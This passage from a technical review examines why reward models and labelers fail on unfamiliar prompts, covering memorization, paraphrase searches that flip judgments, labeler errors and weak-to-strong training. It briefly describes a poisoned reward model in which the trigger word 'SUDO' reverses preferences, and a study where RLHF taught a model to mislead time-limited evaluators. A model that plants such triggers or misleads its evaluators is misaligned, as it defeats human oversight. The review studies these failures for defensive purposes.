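On PRISM, however, the training loss partly produced this result because it included the users' rating gap, following a Llama 2 method that encourages wider score gaps where preferences are clearer. The same pattern appeared on Community, where users gave no ratings. Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate preference strength there from cases in which several users saw the same prompt, but users received a ready-made prompt only about 2% of the time.

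The second finding concerns artifacts of how the datasets were built. On PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. The reward models were not given the language model's name, so they must have relied on its style. Their average scores for the 21 language models closely followed users' ratings, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. Relying on style works well when the user prefers the response from the more popular model. When a user preferred a response from an unpopular model, the reward models did moderately worse on the pair if they had trained on it and much worse if they had not. The training data contains no ratings of a new language model's responses, which may partly explain why response shift hurts performance.

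On Community, where one model wrote all the responses, the artifact came from users with at most a secondary education, for whom held-out accuracy was much lower. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics. They suspect that recruitment explains the gap, because nearly all of these users joined in a second wave aimed at less educated people. But hardly anyone else joined in that wave, so the data cannot separate the effects of education and recruitment.

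The third finding, which bears most directly on unfamiliar prompts, is that the reward models relied more on simple cues when judging held-out pairs. On PRISM, features of length and complexity had more than twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on trained ones (average SHAP values of 0.36 and 0.15). The reward models usually got an unseen pair right when the preferred response was the longer one, but had to memorize pairs in which it was shorter. Similarly, a preference for the response that did what the user asked carried over to new pairs, while a preference for a refusal had to be memorized. Favoring compliance would fail on the question about the neighbor's door when avoiding harm comes first. PRISM also has a few pairs in which the user preferred a response in a language other than English, and the reward models did well on these only after training on them.

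A separate analysis using a sparse autoencoder found the same pattern. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary, where each entry ideally corresponds to one recognizable property. In the PRISM pairs with high memorization, the preferred response was typically brief, sometimes a single word. In pairs that the reward models got right whether or not they had trained on them, the preferred response tended to be long, neutral and fully compliant.

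Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3B model from the same family. They included each pair in eight training runs and left it out of two. The measures correlated strongly with those from the 1B model, and the same features mattered most. The larger model memorized slightly more and was not much better on held-out pairs. This is some evidence that the findings hold across model sizes, but reward models in current use are often larger than 3B.

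The held-out pairs also came from the same datasets as the training pairs, but from different users. Verhoeven and colleagues expect the reliance on length and compliance to persist on prompts further from the training data. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

### Why implicit rewards depend on exact wording

Razin and colleagues worked out a mechanism for one shortcut, the wording of a response. They were trying to explain why implicit rewards often transfer worse than explicit ones, a gap that Lin and colleagues had measured. Both types of reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the score.

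An explicit reward model takes the vector h in which the language model summarizes the prompt and response, and multiplies it by a learned vector u, so that r = u · h. Suppose training takes one small step on a pair in which A beat B, and the summaries themselves stay fixed. The score of any other response C then changes by

Δr(C) = η · g · h(C) · [h(A) − h(B)]

where η is the step size and g is the probability that the reward model had given to the wrong answer. C's score rises if its summary is more like A's than B's. Language models tend to give texts with similar meanings similar summaries, so a lesson about "Yes, I agree" should carry over to "That's right".

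The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens, which must add up to one at each position. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, other natural openings such as "Sure" become less likely. In the equation Razin and colleagues derive, matching tokens always get a positive coefficient, but differing tokens can get a negative one, especially if each would have fitted in the other's place. Training can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response and raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one. This would explain why the implicit reward did far worse than guessing on the paraphrased statements in their controlled test.

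Razin and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case with fixed summaries and single-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on test pairs where neither response appeared in training, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the summaries separate good responses from bad ones. New prompts alone need not cause this failure, though in practice they bring new responses. Razin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can transfer well to new prompts if the responses are the ones used in training.

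Razin and colleagues show that a model's implicit reward can distinguish correct from incorrect responses even if the model can't write correct ones. This counts against a rival explanation, that implicit rewards involve a harder task because the same model must both judge and write good responses. For a reward gap of δ between correct and incorrect responses, the probability of writing a correct one has to grow by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148, so a model that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer can end up with a chance below one in six million and still distinguish correct from incorrect responses perfectly.

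One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward distinguished correct from incorrect routes in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, yet the language model behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes.

The difference in sensitivity to wording also shows up in math. After training on RewardMATH, explicit models scored 98.8% on RewardBench's math pairs and implicit rewards scored 51.5%. The boxed answers in those pairs may explain some of this gap, since formatting is also a matter of tokens. On chat and code, both types were close to guessing after the same training, at 50.5% and 51.7%, so sensitivity to wording cannot fully explain why reward models fail in a new domain. It also doesn't explain why implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback did better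 than explicit ones on math and code, a result that Razin and colleagues do not explain.

### Paraphrases that reverse a judgment

Explicit reward models are also sensitive to wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a project from ETH Zürich, tests whether rewording the responses without changing their meaning can reverse a correct judgment. The procedure keeps the prompt fixed, finds the five tokens in each response to which the reward is most sensitive, and has GPT-4o rewrite the text at those places. It repeats these steps until the worse response scores higher, up to 15 times.

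Depending on the reward model, the search succeeded for 31% to 53% of the correctly ranked pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 28% to 64% of those from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two of the four reward models were recent Skywork models that score very well on standard benchmarks. The TruthfulQA figures warrant caution because three of the four models ranked fewer than 30% of all the TruthfulQA pairs correctly.

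The procedure searches for rewordings that change a judgment, so these rates don't estimate how often an ordinary rewording would change one. GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the meaning, but tone can drift over several rounds. In one example, the reworded version of a sympathetic reply to someone who feels better when drunk began with "Wow". A person might reasonably like that version less.

The team then used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause inside the reward models. On the harmlessness data, a classifier that used the autoencoder's features distinguished flipped pairs from the originals with 92% to 95% accuracy, while the same kind of classifier reached only 51% to 56% on the raw activations. When Claude rather than GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, accuracy for the one reward model tested fell from 94.6% to 72.5%, so the classifier had probably learned some of GPT-4o's style as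 well as signs of instability.

Features that reveal a flipped ranking do not necessarily cause it. To check, the team suppressed the 200 features that had risen most in the altered texts. In one reward model, this restored the correct ranking for 35.4% of the paraphrased pairs, compared with 34.8% when the team suppressed 200 random features. The experiment therefore did not identify the features responsible. The paper suggests that this is because paraphrasing spreads its effect over many features.

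The method did work on a shortcut that other researchers had planted. They had corrupted 10% of the same reward model's training examples so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word to prompts in the harmlessness data reversed 92.5% of the model's correct judgments, even though the responses were unchanged. Suppressing the selected features corrected 95.1% of these reversals, while suppressing random features corrected 14.1%. A cue in the prompt can therefore determine which response the model prefers if training has tied that cue to the labels.

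### A benchmark where paraphrasing changed little

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Personalized RewardBench* that reward models are about as accurate after answers are paraphrased. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. In each pair, one answer addresses what a particular user cares about and the other is designed to avoid it. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reword every answer without changing its content. Accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.8 points across six explicit reward models, and they conclude that the models respond to meaning rather than superficial style.

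Both papers can be right, since one searched for the most damaging rewording and the other used an ordinary one. They also measured different things, and the average accuracy that Ma and colleagues report can hide many reversals. If paraphrasing made 300 correct judgments wrong and 300 wrong ones right, average accuracy would stay the same, although about a fifth of the judgments would have changed.

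The six reward models also had less accuracy to lose on this benchmark, scoring between 59.5% and 68.0% on the original answers. A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "but" scored 61% to 65%. The comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained on pairs from the benchmark and the reward models were not. Still, the reward models could be using some stylistic cue that survives a rewrite, such as length. The baseline is also uncertain. The 8B Skywork model averaged 68.5% in the main results but scored 62.0% on the unaltered answers in this test, a larger difference than any effect of paraphrasing.

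The explicit reward models tested by Razin and colleagues scored 6.5 points lower on UltraFeedback after ordinary paraphrasing. The effect here is smaller, most likely because the two answers in each of these pairs cover different things, and rewording doesn't change that. Reward models may be fairly robust to rewording when responses differ in content but fragile when they are similar. A developer can check this by rewording a sample of pairs several times and counting how many judgments change, separately for pairs with similar and different content.

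### Which explanations rest on an intervention

| Explanation | What the researchers changed | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit rewards depend more on wording | The way of computing the score, and the wording of the responses | Intervention, with a proof for a simplified case |
| Wording can reverse an explicit model's judgment | The wording of both responses | Intervention, but tone may change too |
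| A few internal features cause the paraphrase reversals | The activity of those features | Intervention, which did not support it |
| Reward models memorize easy pairs and artifacts, and use length and compliance elsewhere | Only which users were in the training data | Correlation |

The evidence in the last row is only partly correlational. Verhoeven and colleagues measured counterfactual memorization by training reward models with and without each user's data, which shows that training on this data changed the judgment. Their account of which properties made the difference is correlational, as they acknowledge.

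Retraining could show whether response length and authorship contribute to these errors. To test length, a developer could balance the training data so that the shorter response is preferred as often as the longer one, then check whether the reward model makes fewer errors when the preferred response is short. To test authorship, the developer could remove every response by one language model from the training data, then test on pairs that include that model's responses. A control run should remove the same number of pairs at random, since a smaller training set can lower accuracy by itself.

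## How labels from people and small models worsen on unfamiliar prompts

Most of the tests described so far check the reward model against labels that are assumed to be correct. On unfamiliar kinds of prompts, the labels may be wrong too. A labeler can get a pair wrong for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The labeler lacks knowledge | Two answers give different maximum doses of a drug | A labeler who knows the subject |
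| The labeler lacks time | Two summaries of a long contract, with three minutes to choose | More time or shorter material |
| The labeler has no settled preference | Two equally friendly replies to "Hello" | Allowing ties, or dropping the pair |
| The labeler applies a standard that doesn't fit the prompt | Full instructions for opening the neighbor's door win because they are more complete | Clearer instructions |

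The label doesn't show which of the four causes affected it, because all four lead to the same click. They can also combine, as when a labeler doesn't know the drug and can't look up the dose in 30 seconds.

### Why more labels fix only some errors

Developers often collect several labels for a pair and take the majority. This works well for random errors, which are independent from one labeler to the next. If each of five labelers is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

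10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7 this is 84%, and with 25 labelers it would be 98%.

Systematic errors push most labelers toward the same wrong answer. Suppose each labeler is right 80% of the time on familiar prompts but only 30% of the time on an unfamiliar kind, perhaps because the wrong answers sound more expert. If 20% of the pairs come from the unfamiliar kind, each labeler is still right 70% of the time overall.

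| Labelers per pair | Random errors only | Systematic errors: familiar prompts | Systematic errors: unfamiliar prompts | Systematic errors: all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | over 99.9% | 2% | 80% |

Extra labels lower accuracy on the unfamiliar prompts, and overall accuracy levels off at about 80%.

Model judges, meaning language models that compare or grade responses, also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 mistakes that a specialized grading model made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Three general-purpose language models repeated the mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In the main comparison, the middle verdict of the three never beat the most accurate single judge and scored up to 12.8 points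 lower. This comparison somewhat favors the single judge, because the researchers chose it using the same data.

### Inconsistent people and harm judgments

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many labels do not record a preference. They use PRISM, which the memorization experiments also used, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

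In PRISM, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases, and in 14 had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important. These counts don't show how common either problem is, because the team looked only at inconsistent cases and sorted them by hand.

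PluriHarms has three pairs of prompts that make essentially the same request in different words. Among raters, 24.2% gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 22.2% did so for two about finding flaws in software. For two questions about Goldman Sachs executives, the figure was 5%. The higher figures for the technical requests could mean that people without technical knowledge react to alarming words. The difference could also arise because the Goldman Sachs questions averaged about 6 out of 100 for harm, and ratings that close to the bottom of the scale have little room to differ.

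Ghafouri and colleagues' main result is that removing the less consistent half of raters reversed the majority harm judgment on 18.6% of prompts. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings, and called people with lower ratios more consistent. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

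The published figure of 18.6% probably overstates the effect of the filter. The paper's appendix compares simulated five-person panels drawn from everyone with panels drawn only from the more consistent half or only from the less consistent half. The majority verdict changed on 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) with the more consistent half, and on 11 with the less consistent half. The 18.6% is close to the two counts combined, 28 out of 150.

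The consistency measure also has a weakness, because prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. One self-injury prompt in PluriHarms asks about household items to avoid the risks, and another asks a similar question without giving a reason. Someone who carefully distinguishes such prompts will give more varied ratings within the theme and may count as inconsistent. The experiment therefore shows that harm labels depend on who is on the panel and that the difference between the two groups doesn't cancel out like random error, but not that the filtered labels are better. The team leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

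Developers can't easily screen for the problem in advance. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

### Experts who apply different standards

Experts can still disagree about what makes a response good, though hiring them should help when raters lack knowledge. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 language model responses to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists first practiced together for 90 minutes, and they used eight five-point scales with detailed descriptions.

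The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Averaging the three ratings raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. The team also used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, alpha was below chance, at −0.203.

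One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on that scale, and explained in an interview that a high grade required the response to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another accepted any response that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave an average grade of 3.8. Both applied a clear standard. Adding more psychiatrists with the same range of views would make the average more precise, but it would still be a compromise that may match nobody's view of good care.

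Jafari and colleagues emphasize that raters disagreed strongly about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most. The average deviation between raters was 0.60 points on responses that might support suicidal thoughts, just as high on responses that might reinforce hallucinations, and 0.46 on responses about ADHD. Psychiatrists are familiar with all of these subjects, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

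These figures may overstate disagreement on preference labels. If one psychiatrist is always two points stricter than another, ICC and alpha fall, but both psychiatrists could still prefer the same response in a pair. On boundaries, though, the strict psychiatrist would have called most pairs a tie.

### Judging against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge answers when they have little time. In one task, evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a story was correct, after seeing a model's choice and its argument. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read. Even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning, evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In a programming task with a ten-minute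 limit, they were wrong 31% of the time.

RLHF made the responses harder to judge. Evaluators' error rates rose to between 48% and 59% on the stories and to 46% on the programs, while the model barely improved at either task. With one of the two reward models for the stories, evaluators accepted 65% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 41% before training. That comparison used only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the shift was in the responses, not the prompts.

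The experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code and found that the reward models for the story task never saw the story. The policy saw only a short extract, which left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. A policy trained this way has little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. They reran one of the three settings with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%.

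Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. The original error rates are still valid measurements of how people judged those responses, but they are weak evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. They also don't show how many errors the time limit caused, because Wen and colleagues had no comparison group with unlimited time.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides later evidence that points in the same direction, though it is not a replication. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and on one benchmark it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language. The experiment measured the language but not how often people accepted a wrong answer.

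### When a small model's labels match human ones

A small model costs much less than a person and can label any number of pairs. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, on part of the human labels in HH-RLHF, then used its implicit reward to label the remaining pairs. Larger models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on the human labels for the same pairs, and sometimes better.

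The small model's labels agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li say this did so little damage because the disagreements were mostly on pairs of responses similar in quality and because the human labels were noisy too. When Tao and Li scored the responses with a separate, larger reward model, its scores agreed with the small model's labels in 44.3% of the disagreements.

A third possibility is that the outcome measure isn't very sensitive to label quality. The same large reward model scored the trained policies. A student trained on all of the small model's labels gained 2.61 points over the untrained model, and a student trained only on the labels that contradicted the human ones gained 1.79, about two thirds as much. Some of the gain probably comes from learning to write like an assistant, which a student would learn from almost any of these labels.

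The evidence that weak labels beat human labels is also weaker than the evidence that they match them. Over five random splits of the data, students averaged 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. The variances were 0.12 and 0.14, so a typical run differed from its average by about 0.35 points, more than twice the gap between the two averages. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, it chose each type of student about half the time.

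The experiment involved no prompt shift. The small model learned from pairs in one random part of a dataset and labeled pairs in another, and a second test on summaries of Reddit posts split its data the same way. The results therefore can't show what happens when a weak labeler labels an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

Human labels can also be poor enough that a model easily matches their quality. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), raters judged whether summaries were consistent with their sources. Agreement with expert ratings, measured by alpha, was −0.35 for the typical crowd worker and 0.65 for Gemma 3, a model judge. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that untrained people barely agreed with each other about the quality of emotional support, with ICCs of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on three scales, while two model judges agreed substantially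 with the average of two clinically trained experts.

### Model judges across languages and fields

Researchers can vary how familiar a prompt is by putting the same content into different languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Fu and Liu had five judges score the same material in 25 languages. Agreement between languages was low, with an average kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was even lower for languages with little training text, and neither larger models nor multilingual training improved it.

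Mehrabi and colleagues tested four judges in 27 languages and found that the same change can help one judge and hurt another. Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on a five-point scale but lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Both judges scored the same texts, most of which were human-written references.

Choosing between two responses seems to stay more reliable on unfamiliar prompts than scoring one. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the pairwise accuracy of each judge and reward model varied by at most 5% across languages, while scores for single responses shifted much more. If a judge gives every Swahili response an extra point, its choice between two Swahili responses stays the same. The 5% figure slightly overstates their reliability, because two of the reward models were 7 points less accurate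 in Russian than in English on safety pairs, and the measure counts ties as correct.

Results in one group of languages may not carry over to another. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a judge agreed about equally well with native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, with kappas of 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65, but the check used only about 100 comparisons and one speaker per language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested pairwise judges in 15 languages and found they did best in European languages, worse in Asian ones and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. They did better in Italian than in Japanese or Chinese, even though Italian is the lower-resource language, so the amount of training text can't fully explain the differences.

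Agreement between experts and a model judge also varies widely across specialist fields. *Before the Action* (2026) compared their rankings of 16 language models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.97 in finance, 0.85 in social science and 0.53 in biomedicine. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the difference. High agreement on a ranking doesn't mean that the individual labels are right, since each rank averages many comparisons and random errors partly cancel.

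Judges can do much worse than this on real clinical questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), the average tau between a judge's rankings and those of clinical specialists was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favored its own answers. Combining several judges gave a tau of −0.067, which is what the calculation above would predict if they share errors. The judges still generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best.

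One likely reason for such errors is that judges rely on surface cues when they lack knowledge. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a judge used reference answers to decide whether other answers were correct, and its agreement with medical experts reached a kappa of 0.649. When they disagreed, the judge had tended to rely on overlap in wording with the reference, while the experts looked for medically relevant mistakes.

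### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

A labeler, like a reward model, may do worse on new prompts only because the pairs of answers are harder to compare. Training on more medical examples should help a labeler who finds medical questions unfamiliar, but it may do little if the two answers are hard for anyone to tell apart.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, separate unfamiliarity from difficulty for model judges. They trained judges on pairs of solutions to olympiad-style math problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution by the same model. Judges trained on weaker models' solutions were less accurate on stronger models' solutions. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes, so the researchers also trained judges on the stronger models' solutions and tested both groups on the same pairs, which meant that difficulty couldn't explain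 a gap between them. The judges trained on stronger models' solutions were up to 7.6 points more accurate.

Nearly all the judges were less accurate on new questions than on new solutions to questions from their training data. However, the new questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the test covered unseen questions but not unfamiliar kinds of questions.

| Evidence | What varies | Familiarity or difficulty |
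|---|---|---|
| Same content in many languages | Language | Mainly familiarity |
| Singh and colleagues, new questions | Whether the judge trained on the question | Familiarity, but only with individual questions |
| Singh and colleagues, stronger models | Responses | Both, but retraining isolates familiarity |
| Tao and Li, close and clear pairs | Gap in quality | Difficulty |
| Wen and colleagues, before and after RLHF | Responses | Mainly difficulty |
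| Jafari and colleagues | Clinical subject | Neither was controlled, but the experts knew every subject |
| *Before the Action* | Specialist field | Both at once |

None of the studies of human labelers compares familiar and unfamiliar prompts of equal difficulty. People probably do worse on unfamiliar prompts, but these studies don't measure how much worse.

### Auditing labelers on a new kind of prompt

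Before an audit, the developer has to decide what the labels should represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that labelers may stand in for the developer, supply evidence about facts, or represent a population that should have a say. Items with known answers are a fair test of labelers in the first two roles. If labelers represent a population, an unusual answer isn't a mistake, and low agreement may only reflect differences of opinion.

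The audit itself can then run as follows:

1. Give the same labelers a mix of familiar pairs and pairs of the new kind, under the same instructions. Without the familiar pairs, there is no way to tell whether a low figure is due to the new prompts.
2. Show some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. By their estimate, 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. Swapping the order of the two responses the second time also catches people who favor a position.
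3. Include pairs with known answers, such as questions with a checkable result or responses into which an expert has inserted a mistake. Inserted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones. Give a random half of the labelers much more time on these pairs.
4. Have at least two experts independently label one or two hundred of the new pairs, and keep each expert's labels separate.

The repeats and the known answers together show how much more labels could help. Suppose labelers make the same choice twice on 68% of the repeated pairs. If someone makes their usual choice with probability q each time, the chance of a match is q² + (1 − q)², so q is 0.8. Suppose they are also right on 62% of the pairs with known answers. If their usual choice is correct on a share s of those pairs, then

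0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.62

and s is 0.7. Asking the same people again and again could therefore raise accuracy from 62% to about 70%. Asking more people like them won't do much better if they share the same mistakes. The estimate assumes that q is the same for every pair and that nobody remembers their first answer.

Repeated judgments are less informative for models, which may give the same wrong answer every time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a case in which two small judge models gave highly repeatable results that correlated only weakly with a human panel's ratings.

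The developer should compare the labelers' agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing research reports matched individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other 58% of the time. Measured agreement also depends on how the developer combines the experts' labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on 51%.

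| Result on the new pairs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Labelers often change their choice, but not on familiar pairs | No settled preference |
| Choices are stable but often wrong, and extra time helps | Lack of time |
| Choices are stable but often wrong, and extra time doesn't help | Lack of knowledge |
| Known answers are mostly right, but labelers differ from experts who agree with each other | A standard that doesn't fit |
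| Experts disagree with each other | No agreed standard, so the developer has to choose one |

If the problem is knowledge, the developer can send prompts of that kind to a stronger judge.

For yes-or-no labels, such as whether a response is correct, a developer can also use known answers to measure how often a labeler approves good and bad responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these rates to correct the estimated share of good responses, and allows the rates to differ between parts of the data. Suppose a labeler approves 65% of responses to a new kind of prompt. If the labeler approves 90% of correct responses and 40% of incorrect ones, the true share of correct responses is (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 50%. If the developer had measured the rates on familiar prompts, where the labeler approves only 10% of incorrect responses, the same calculation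 would give 69%, which is too high. The developer therefore has to measure the rates on the new kind of prompt. Even then, the method corrects only the overall share and doesn't show which labels are wrong.

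## When a weak labeler has to label unfamiliar prompts

A developer whose labelers do badly on a new kind of prompt may have nobody better to ask. Their labels can still be useful if a stronger model trained on them corrects some of the errors. This depends on how bad the labels are and how easily the model learns the labelers' mistakes.

### What happens without any shift

In the weak-to-strong experiments of Burns and colleagues, the labeler's training data, the data it labeled and the test data all came from the same source, so there was no distribution shift. The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles, and the comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. On the language tasks, the largest students often closed more than half of the gap between the labeler and a model trained on gold labels. On the preference comparisons,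 the share of the gap closed, called performance gap recovered (PGR), was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

One reason is that students copied the labeler's mistakes. When the labeler was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 5 points on the preference data, but finding that moment requires gold labels. Students also agreed with their labelers more often than the labelers were right. If a labeler is right on 70% of pairs and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student must repeat the labeler's wrong answer on at least 15% of all pairs.

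Burns and colleagues also tried an extra loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Nothing they tried worked nearly as well on preferences. Passing labels through a chain of increasingly large models helped on chess but made no difference on preferences.

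### Moving the labeler to new data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) adds a distribution shift to this setup. The labeler learns from one kind of data and labels another, and the student is trained and tested on the second kind. Because the student's test data is the same kind as its training data, the shift can affect the student only through the labels.

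Their first experiment used photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and 19 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and frost. The labeler was AlexNet, an early image network, and the student was a stronger network. The student recovered 74% of the gap on clean photographs but did worse than its labeler on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

That count comes from averaging two versions of the experiment. In the first, which used AlexNet as downloaded, PGR was negative for 6 corruptions. In the second, which retrained AlexNet's final layer with five random seeds, it was negative for 14. One of the 14 is fog, where the reported accuracies show a small gain (from 13.92% to 14.04%), so the negative PGR is probably a mistake. Without fog, the combined count would be 10.

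The student's losses were mostly small. In the second version, the worst was on glass blur, where the labeler was right on 9.6% of images and the student on 7.8%. For all 11 corruptions, the labeler was right on less than a quarter of the images, and for one type of noise on only 4%. So the experiment shows that a student can't make up for very bad labels. It is less informative about a preference labeler whose accuracy falls from, say, 70% to 60%.

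Jeon and colleagues also tested more natural shifts. The table gives accuracy on the new data. The fourth column is for a student trained on the plain average of three labelers. RAVEN is the method Jeon and colleagues propose.

| New data | Labeler | Student of one labeler | Student of three, equal weights | RAVEN | Gold-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photos from new cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
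| Tissue images from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 68.2% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| US medical exams, after Indian ones | 25.7% | 26.0% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 27.6% |

The review figures are for Llama models and the exam figures are for a 7B student. When a student was trained by a single labeler, it scored below that labeler only on the satellite images, by half a point. In a variant where each labeler had learned from different cameras, the student scored 48.4% on the wildlife photos, while the labelers scored 53.8%. Students thus did worse than their labelers mainly on images. On text they always matched or beat them, although the medical labeler was barely better than guessing among four answers, which left its student little room to do worse.

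### Labelers that look alike until the data changes

The labelers in the image experiments differed only in their random seeds and training settings. On familiar data, their accuracies were all within about 2 points of their average. On the new data, their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.6 points for the wildlife photos, 5.2 for the tissue images and 2.9 for the satellite images.

Researchers call the cause underspecification, which means that many rules fit the familiar data equally well and chance decides which one a model learns. On the carpet question, for example, a labeler that prefers longer answers and one that prefers more steps would make the same choice, but they may disagree elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) derives this effect for a simple model with random features, where two random choices of features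 give the same error on familiar data but can perform differently when the inputs shift. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes the same pattern in trained networks, which vary widely on new data when only the random seed differs.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. They disagreed more when their underlying language models had been pretrained from different seeds. So a panel of labelers fine-tuned from one small model will probably share more mistakes than a panel fine-tuned from separately pretrained models.

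On the Amazon reviews, the labelers' accuracy barely varied between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.06 points. If the labelers were that similar, picking the best one can't explain why RAVEN did 2.7 points better than equal weights there.

### How RAVEN chooses whom to trust

If some labelers cope with the new data better than others, the student should learn mostly from those. The difficulty is finding them without gold labels. RAVEN (Robust AdaptiVe wEightiNg) works as follows:

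1. Train several labelers on the familiar data, usually three, with different random seeds.
2. Have every labeler label all the new data, and set aside the examples on which they all give the same answer.
3. Train the student on those examples only, using the plain average of the labels. This phase takes 10% to 50% of training.
4. Bring in the remaining examples. For each small batch, combine the labels using the current weights, then take one step to improve the student and one to adjust the weights.
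5. After each step, rescale the weights so that they stay positive and add up to one. Repeat until training ends.

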